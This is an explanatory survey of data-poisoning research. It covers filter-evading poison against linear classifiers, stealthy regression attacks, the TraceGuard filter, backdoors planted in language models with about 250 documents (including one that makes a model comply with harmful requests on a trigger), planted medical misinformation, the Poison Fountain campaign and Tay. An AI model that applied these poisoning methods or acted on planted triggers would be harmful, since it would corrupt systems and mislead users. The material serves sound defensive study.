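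Ru and colleagues explain that gibberish and real text hardly ever share a beginning, so what the model learns to predict after random tokens does not conflict with what it should predict after an English sentence. Random tokens also offer almost nothing to learn beyond their frequencies, so fitting them worsens the model's predictions on real text very little. Repeated passes over the data may also have helped, since even at 20% noise the model was trained on all the clean text many times. As in the experiments with mislabelled digits, none of the good data had been removed.

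Ru and colleagues trained a fifth model on data with 5% noise, most of it drawn from about 2,000 of the 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary. This noise has more of a pattern than evenly spread noise, and the model's loss on clean text was lower. Yet the linear classifiers averaged 69.8%, which is 1.4 points below the model without noise. Ru and colleagues conclude that prediction loss does not fully determine how useful a model is. The evidence for harm is thin, because the gap disappeared (71.1% against 71.0%) when they replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks, and they trained only one model for each kind of noise.

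A larger GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, behaved much the same at 5% noise. After 100,000 training steps, its loss was 2.83, compared with 2.82 on clean data. On text from Wikipedia and scientific papers, the small models trained with noise even had lower loss than the one trained without it. Ru and colleagues leave this result for further study.

The proof assumes that noise and clean text never begin the same way, but deliberately poisoned text may not meet this assumption. An attacker who wants a model to misbehave in ordinary use can write false continuations for the kinds of sentences users will type. The poisoned and clean text then train the model to predict different continuations of the same beginnings.

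## Experiments in which the attacker knows the filter

The filters in the laboratory tests often recovered much of the accuracy lost to poisoning, but the algorithms that designed the poison did not account for the filters. An attacker who expects a filter to drop distant records has no reason to supply them. Koh and colleagues therefore fixed the filters first and then searched for poison that would pass them.

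### Five filters against 3% poison

The experiments covered five outlier scores: distance to the class centroid, the slab score, training loss, distance from the main subspace, and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter fits its score on the contaminated data and drops the highest-scoring 5% of each class. A linear SVM is then trained on the rest. The attacker may add poisoned records equal in number to 3% of the clean ones. Any of the five filters would remove every poisoned record if the attacker divided them evenly between the two classes and they all scored higher than the clean records.

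The filters defeated all the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but poison designed to pass them was far more damaging. Adding poison equal to 3% of the training set raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. For the 4,137 emails in the Enron training set, that is about 124 poisoned messages. The attacks evade a broad range of filters simultaneously, so the attacker does not need to guess which one the defender will choose.

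On Enron, however, a filter that the attacker knows may still prevent about a third of the damage. The same amount of poison raised the error by 21 points here, with filters, and by 31.9 points in tests by Suya and colleagues, without a filter. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different attacks.

In tests by Suya and colleagues, 3% poison did far less harm to two picture datasets, the digits and Dogfish, than to Enron, even without a filter. A filter further limits which records an attacker can use. With 30% poison, however, an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues did serious damage to both picture datasets despite a filter.

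### Why the filters miss the poison

Koh and colleagues group outlier scores by how easily a few records can change them. The nearest-neighbour score is the easiest to change, because a handful of poisoned records placed close together make one another look normal. Clustering also helps the attacker against the subspace and training-loss scores. A cluster can become one of the main directions of variation, so its records no longer have unusual subspace scores. The classifier is also more likely to fit clustered poison, since fitting one record in the cluster means fitting them all, and this lowers the poison's training loss.

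In the two-class example from earlier sections, eleven records at −20 labelled positive were enough to reverse the classifier. The reversed classifier labels those records positive, so their loss is low, and it misclassifies 98% of the clean positives. A loss filter that used this classifier would delete clean positives first.

The centroid score would still catch the records at −20. Poison that makes up 3% of the data cannot move a centroid far, so poisoned records can't evade this score just by clustering together. They have to lie within its limits. Koh and colleagues treat those limits as constraints and search for the most damaging records that satisfy them. With thousands of features, the permitted region is wide enough to contain records that do a lot of harm. Steinhardt and colleagues compute certified bounds on how much harm such a region allows.

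Running all five filters together and dropping every record that any of them flags would not solve the problem. A poisoned record that passes each filter separately would still get through, and the rule could discard up to a quarter of each class. Combining the scores helps only if poisoned records that pass all five filters do less harm than those that pass one.

Filtering may work much better when the attacker has not planned for the outlier score it uses. For example, the gradient-based filter *Sever* did much better on Enron against poison generated by Koh and colleagues' algorithm.

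### Two locations are enough

A defender might hope that clustering weakens an attack, because an attacker who could spread the records out would have more ways to influence the classifier. Koh and colleagues prove that for simple linear classifiers this is not so. Their theorem assumes that

- the classifier is a two-class SVM or a logistic regression, which the defender trains by minimising the average loss plus a penalty on large weights;
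- the filter permits a fixed set of records, whatever the attacker does;
- for each label, the permitted set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted records is also permitted.

Under these conditions, if an attacker can produce a classifier with some number of poisoned records, the attacker can also produce it with at most that many records placed at two distinct locations, one for each label. The theorem allows fractional copies of a record, but this matters little when there are a hundred copies.

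With an SVM, the attacker can replace different poisoned records that share a label with copies of their average. Each record on the wrong side of the margin pulls on the weights in proportion to its features, so three records at −1, −2 and −6 labelled positive pull exactly as hard as three copies of their average, −3. The filter accepts the average because the set of records it accepts is convex. Poisoned records on the right side of the margin exert no pull, so the attacker can leave them out. In logistic regression, records with a larger loss pull harder, so the attacker needs a weighted average, but the shape of the logistic loss means that no extra copies are needed.

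Real filters only partly meet these conditions. A filter fitted on contaminated data changes with the poison, so its permitted set is not fixed. If the fitted summary stays constant, the centroid, slab, subspace and loss filters have convex permitted sets. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, because it can permit two separate groups of records and exclude the space between them. This does little to help the defender, because the nearest-neighbour filter fails to flag poisoned records that are tightly clustered.

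If the poison sits at two points, deleting exact duplicates achieves little because near-copies have almost the same effect. In the text experiments, word counts must be whole numbers, so Koh and colleagues round fractional counts at random, which can make copies of one point differ. Deleting near-duplicates would be a stronger defence, but the defender would have to choose how close two records may be, and an attacker who knew that distance could spread the poison slightly wider. Ordinary spam also contains many near-identical messages, which a spam filter needs to learn from.

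Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on large weights, can make the classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, even though it limits the influence of any one record. This happens because the classifier becomes less able to fit the small share of poisoned records.

Suppose every poisoned email contains one word that no clean email uses. An SVM can fit these emails by giving that word a large weight, without changing how it treats other mail. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖*w*‖² and the poison amounts to 3% of the clean data, the weight can reach at most about 0.029/λ. Fitting the poison might take a weight of 4. With λ = 0.001 the limit is 29, so the SVM fits the poisoned emails and they stop pulling on the other weights. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 0.29, so the poisoned emails stay on the wrong side of the boundary and keep pulling on the weights of ordinary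 words. A real attacker would avoid using such a word, but a classifier with thousands of features has many subtler ways to fit a few unusual emails.

### How much the attacker should know

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's whole training procedure. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might know less, but they defend the assumption by appealing to security by design, the principle that a system should be safe even against opponents who know how it works.

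Some attackers choose the test cases themselves, such as someone who wants a "fake news" classifier to accept every page from a particular website. An indiscriminate attacker has no such list, but Koh and colleagues show that strong attacks are still possible without the test data. The clean training records come from the same distribution, so the attacker can use them instead. An attacker who also lacked the clean training records would have to estimate the filter's limits from similar data, and would probably do less damage.

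*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark study from 2021, found that poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to changes in the test set-up and may not carry over to realistic settings. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, also from 2021, listed being "easily overcome by adaptive attacks" as one flaw of existing defences. Adaptive attacks are designed with a particular defence in mind.

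Both criticisms can be right. A published attack may fail when someone changes the classifier or the training settings, but an attacker who cares about the result can adjust the attack. How much the attacker should be assumed to know depends on the system. Anyone could read the open-source code of SpamBayes, whereas a company that keeps both its data and its filter private faces a less informed attacker. The 24% error on Enron is best read as a warning about systems that attackers can inspect.

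The restriction to linear classifiers is a more serious limitation. Koh and colleagues' theorem does not cover models with non-convex losses, which include neural networks, and they leave these as an open problem. Later work on neural networks mostly concerns targeted and backdoor attacks. *TraceGuard* cites two studies, from 2020 and 2023, in which adaptive attacks succeeded while making the internal features of poisoned records resemble those of clean ones. Such attacks undermine spectral signatures and similar filters.

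*Not All Poisons Are Created Equal* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that the poisoned examples that make a targeted attack work become isolated during training, meaning that few other examples have similar gradients. Its method, EPIC, drops isolated examples, which greatly reduced the success of two strong attacks. In the *SAGE* tests, EPIC stopped most attacks while missing most of the poison, a result that is less puzzling if only a few of the poisoned images matter. However, the two attacks in Yang and colleagues' paper are older than EPIC, so their success rates don't show what an attacker who planned for it could do.

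### Stealthy poison against an unknown filter

A defender might keep the filter secret instead. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested how much protection this gives to models that predict numbers. Their attacker knows the training data, the features and the model but has no information about the defence. The attacker only assumes that defenders look for records with large errors, and chooses poison to maximise

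α · (error on clean validation data) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection).

The risk of detection is lowest for records about one standard deviation above or below the clean model's predictions, where many unpoisoned records also lie. The attacker ignores detection when α = 1, and stealth matters most when α = 0.1.

The experiments used four datasets, on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. The defences included *Trim*, *Sever* and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured the gain from each defence as the reduction in test error, as a percentage of the error without the defence. If a defence raises the error from 0.20 to 0.25, the gain is −25%.

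Against the stealthiest attack, most defences gave worse predictions than no defence at all. Even when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only at low contamination rates, such as below 15% of all records. The results for neural networks were similar, though worse overall on the loan data.

A negative gain shows that a defence can fail against an attacker who knows only what most defences have in common. It doesn't show that stealthy attacks are the most harmful, because stealthy poison did less damage than unrestricted poison. The defences therefore had less accuracy to recover, but still lost some by deleting clean records or giving them less weight.

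The contamination rates are also much higher than the 3% that Koh and colleagues used. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that high rates are realistic for sensor data. Companies often buy sensors from only a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one flaw can compromise many of them with little extra effort. The attacker can then make small changes to many records instead of large changes to a few.

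At high rates, the poison also corrupts the model that the defence uses to find it. In an artificial example, *Trim* was given the exact number of records to remove, but it began to miss poisoned records once they made up about 24% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that the fitted line had by then moved so far towards the poisoned records that clean records had errors at least as large as theirs.

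They propose a defence called BayesClean, which has no quota of records to remove. It fits a linear regression that estimates a variance for each prediction as well as a value:

σ²(*x*) = 1/β + *x*ᵀΣ*x*.

Here 1/β is the estimated noise in the data, and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the model's weights. BayesClean drops records that lie too many multiples of σ from their predicted values. When poison disagrees with the clean data, the estimated noise rises and the range of accepted values widens. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when poison exceeded roughly 20–30% of the data, and about as well as the others at low rates against unrestricted attacks. The attacker had not planned for BayesClean either, and a better-informed one might be able to exploit the widening range.

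DUTI, a rival defence, uses a small set of trusted records to find the training records that most affect the error on that set. It also performed well, except on the Boston house prices. Trusted data give the defender a reference point that the attacker cannot move, which is also why the filters of Steinhardt and colleagues did so much better with the true centroids. But a small trusted sample cannot supply the true centroids of a whole dataset, and even a filter with perfect reference data has to accept records from a region wide enough to include the honest ones.

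### Combining signals that the attacker needs

*TraceGuard*, a 2026 filter for collections of images with captions or other text, is designed around properties that an attack cannot lose without becoming weaker. Most filters look for signs that happen to accompany poison, such as an implausible caption, and an attacker can optimise these away one at a time. To change a model trained on a large clean collection, a small set of poisoned examples has to teach it the same thing repeatedly, so the examples may repeat a phrase across unrelated pictures or link one kind of picture to text about another.

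The filter looks for such patterns with six measurements, which it computes with publicly available image and text models before the downstream model is trained. One asks whether the text of example *i* resembles the texts of the *k* examples with the most similar images:

support(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ*ⱼ* similarity(text *i*, text *j*).

The first measurement, support, is low for a photograph of a dog with a caption about a cat, because similar photographs have captions about dogs. The second reverses the roles of image and text. The third and fourth compare an example's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts. The fifth is how common the example's most frequent phrase is in the whole collection, and the sixth is how much the support rises when the filter deletes one phrase from the text.

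*TraceGuard* turns these measurements into five rankings and counts how many place an example near the top. If the rankings were independent and "near the top" meant the highest 10%, a clean example would have only a 0.9% chance of being near the top of at least three. The rankings share measurements, so the real probability is likely higher, but agreement between them still helps separate poison from examples that are unusual in one harmless way. The filter sets how much to remove based on where agreement drops in the ranking, so the defender does not have to know the contamination rate.

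Across 19 combinations of a targeted or backdoor attack with a training task, *TraceGuard* removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the measure of the attack's success fell to 1% or less after training on the filtered data. At these average rates, filtering a million examples, 10,000 of them poisoned, would leave 160 poisoned examples and discard about 53,000 clean ones, so roughly five of every six discarded examples would be clean.

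*TraceGuard* uses an approximation to derive the influence an attacker needs. It describes the link between that influence and the patterns the filter measures as an empirical prediction, which the derivation does not guarantee. An attacker might therefore reinforce the same lesson without repeating phrases or disturbing the neighbourhoods that the filter checks. In stress tests that gave attackers complete knowledge of *TraceGuard*, some adaptive attacks evaded detection. The filter also removed examples from collections that contained no poison.

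## Evidence from large language models and systems in use

Most of the experiments in earlier sections poisoned at least 1% of the data. A large language model with 13 billion parameters may train on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is about 1.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more text.

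### Backdoors from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions, and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

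Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's output rose by more than 50.

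With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table shows how small a share of the data 250 documents can be. Its last column gives the number of tokens discarded by a filter that drops 5% of the data, divided by the number of poisoned tokens.

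| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Tokens dropped per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1,400 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 4,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 17,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 31,000 |

Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

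The likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model to write something else after the trigger. This agrees with what Manoj and Blum proved for linear classifiers.

Training on clean data after the attack weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been distributed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They also did not run a data filter or establish whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. A filter for unpredictable text might well catch the poisoned documents that end in hundreds of random tokens.

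### Dropping a fixed share of a very large dataset

If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model contains 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. A filter that drops the highest-scoring 5% removes 13 million documents, including all the poisoned ones if they score highest. If the poisoned documents score like ordinary ones, the filter removes 12 or 13 of them on average, and the backdoor probably survives.

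To get from 250 poisoned documents down to 100, the filter has to catch 60% of them. The attacker can respond by supplying more. If the filter catches a share *r* of the poison and the rest is equally effective, the attacker needs

250 / (1 − *r*)

documents to have 250 left. At a detection rate of 95%, that is 5,000 documents. At 98.4%, the average that *TraceGuard* achieved on images with text, it is about 15,600, which is still only 0.006% of the dataset. A good filter therefore makes the attack considerably more expensive, but the number of documents needed does not grow with the dataset, while the number of clean documents that a 5% filter discards does.

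Poisoning at such low rates is particularly hard to detect with scores based on a direction of unusual variation. When one record in a million is poisoned, the theorem of Tran and colleagues guarantees the success of a spectral filter only if the average poisoned record lies at least about 2,400 standard deviations from the average clean one. The filter may succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee has little practical value at that rate.

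Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the poisoning, because the test questions do not contain the trigger. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues found that poisoned and unpoisoned models performed similarly on standard benchmarks. The poisoned models also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses a similar phrase may still miss the poisoning.

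### False medical claims in training text

Poisoning without a trigger can also go undetected by benchmarks, as Alber, Yang and colleagues showed in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises the paper in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The researchers planted false medical information in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from about 2,000 articles. The team had used AI to write 150,000 such articles within 24 hours.

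*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that poisoning did not change scores on standard language benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, also reports that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and presumably few of them concern the claims the attacker chose. The developer would need to test the model with questions on the affected subject that could prompt it to repeat the misinformation.

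Alber and colleagues proposed screening the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the clinical review, the method caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because it checks claims against medical knowledge rather than measuring how unusual the text looks, fluent wording does not help a false claim pass. However, it can only check claims that the graph covers. It also works after training and leaves the poisoned text in the data, so its detection rate is not comparable with that of an outlier filter.

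Filtering the data can also fail completely. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including isolation forest and spectral signatures.

### What published filters do with planted text

Developers of open models publish their *curation pipelines*, the sequences of filters that turn crawled web pages into training text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, published the pipeline for Dolma 3, the training data for its Olmo 3 models. The pipeline extracts the main text from each page, applies rules about length, symbols and repetition, checks the language, and then keeps pages that a classifier rates highly enough for their topic. These steps remove junk and many unusual documents, but none of them checks for deliberate poisoning.

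Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would pass through this pipeline. They studied public comments on web pages, which let outsiders add text to sites they don't own. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the text into archived copies. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the remaining filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

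0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The pipeline discards most planted text, but also most genuine text. Pages with their original comments passed the last set of filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. Their estimate may be too high for sites with hidden protections against bots, and another developer's pipeline might give a different figure.

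They also trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in held-out comparisons. The table gives the results in percent when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning, clean | Before instruction tuning, poisoned | After instruction tuning, clean | After instruction tuning, poisoned |
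|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3 | 73.9 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| 260 million | 53.3 | 73.0 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 54.0 |

Instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of helpful answers, removed most of the bias in the largest model without any filtering. This is encouraging, but even that model is small by current standards, and a preference for one company over another may be easier to remove than a backdoor.

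The absolute amount of poisoned data seems to matter here too. About 260,000 poisoned tokens raised the preference by 9.5 points in the 65-million-parameter model, and about 280,000 raised it by 11.1 points in a 709-million-parameter model, although the poisoned share was a tenth as large in the larger model. This is only a rough indication, because other pairs of results match less closely and the models differ in size as well as data.

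Some developers have another model rewrite part of their training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from poison that relied on strange strings, such as text meant to produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in more natural poison. A rewriting model cleans up odd-looking text but is meant to preserve its meaning.

One of the researchers works at the Allen Institute for AI, so their account of current practice comes partly from a developer. The researchers write that quality filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". They suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They caution that the major AI companies' crawlers and filters may differ from the public ones, so the study's results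 may not reflect how well those companies screen their data.

### The Poison Fountain campaign

In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and how easily companies could remove the material.

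In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of that question. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found that 68% contained at least one false claim, misuse of a programming interface or logical error. Zhang and colleagues then ran the collected text and code through reconstructions of four public curation pipelines, three for web text and one for code. The table gives the percentage that the pipelines kept.

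| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 | – |
| unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 | – |
| genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6 |
| unfiltered code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0 |

The code pipeline hardly distinguished the poison from genuine code. Of the sampled code documents, 66.5% had errors before filtering, as did 65.2% of those that passed. The filters check properties such as syntactic validity, and nearly all of the code was syntactically valid. The comparison with unfiltered web pages is less informative because only 28% of those pages were in English. The pipelines removed Poison Fountain text mostly because of a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

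Filtering by an outlier score based on predictability would have been worse than not filtering. The median perplexity of Poison Fountain text was 31, compared with 42 for text from the FineWeb dataset, so a filter that dropped the least predictable documents would tend to drop genuine ones first. When Zhang and colleagues ran the quality classifier from the DCLM-baseline pipeline alone, it also favored poisoned text, passing 42.6% of it but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

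Checking content is harder to automate than checking style. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

They also tested three published attacks known to change a model's behaviour, comparing each poisoned document with its clean original. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. For film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, a perplexity filter removed slightly more of the poisoned versions, but none of the three text pipelines includes that filter.

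Poison that can pass a filter matters only if a crawler collects it first. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents (ten code and four text), all from the developer's site. Zhang and colleagues found another site that served the material independently, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The StarCoder2 pipeline takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% survival rate applies only if somebody uploads the poisoned code to one.

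Nepenthes, a related tool, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with computer-generated nonsense. Two monthly crawls from 2025 captured 36 Nepenthes pages. Zhang and colleagues found only one among the more than 443 million documents that these crawls supplied to the released FineWeb dataset, so the filters and other selection steps kept almost all of this material out.

These figures do not measure damage to a model, because Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the material. They also did not report any loss of accuracy from the campaign. Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, all of which trained the model to do the same thing. Errors scattered over many subjects would probably need many more documents to have a noticeable effect. Commercial crawlers may have collected more than Common Crawl did, but their operators do not publish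 what they store.

### Incidents in other systems

The best-known incident in a deployed system is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recount that users sent it harmful messages and that it was posting similar ones within 24 hours. They give no figure for a loss of accuracy. Filtering by outlier score would also have been difficult, because abusive messages stop being outliers if enough users send them.

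Some recent incidents that people describe as poisoned training probably did not involve training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a false article naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. Developers could hardly have trained and released new models in that time, so the chatbots most likely found the article by searching the web. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to such campaigns, and a false report of President Trump's death that appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. That report could also have come from a live search. Filtering training data does not protect a system from false pages it retrieves while answering.

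The accuracy losses for spam filters in earlier sections come from controlled experiments, which do not measure how much accuracy a working mail service loses to spammers. Attackers could use malware-sharing platforms to poison malware classifiers, but this opportunity is not evidence of how often they succeed or how much damage they cause.

### How practitioners rank and handle poisoning

Companies were worried about poisoning well before the recent work on language models. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) and asked which attack would hurt them most. Poisoning was the most common answer, with ten naming it. Six named model theft, and four named backdoors, which the interviewers listed separately from poisoning.

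Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only six of all 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said that attacks on machine-learning systems looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against manipulation, and some organisations expected the companies that sold them machine-learning services to handle this security.

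The ranking reflects what people feared rather than how often attacks happened. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Tay's fame may explain why poisoning came first, and a financial technology firm in the study mentioned Tay. Their sample was weighted heavily towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and included no start-ups.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later quantitative survey, found that practitioners had encountered both poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. This is better evidence that attacks occur in practice, though the poisoning they encountered may not have measurably reduced accuracy. Respondents gave business, financial and ethical reasons for taking attacks seriously.

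In a much smaller survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that people who had studied or worked in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning had no statistically significant association with concern, but a survey this small could easily have missed one. If the pattern is real, the people who choose and clean training data may be less alert to poisoning than colleagues who never handle the data.
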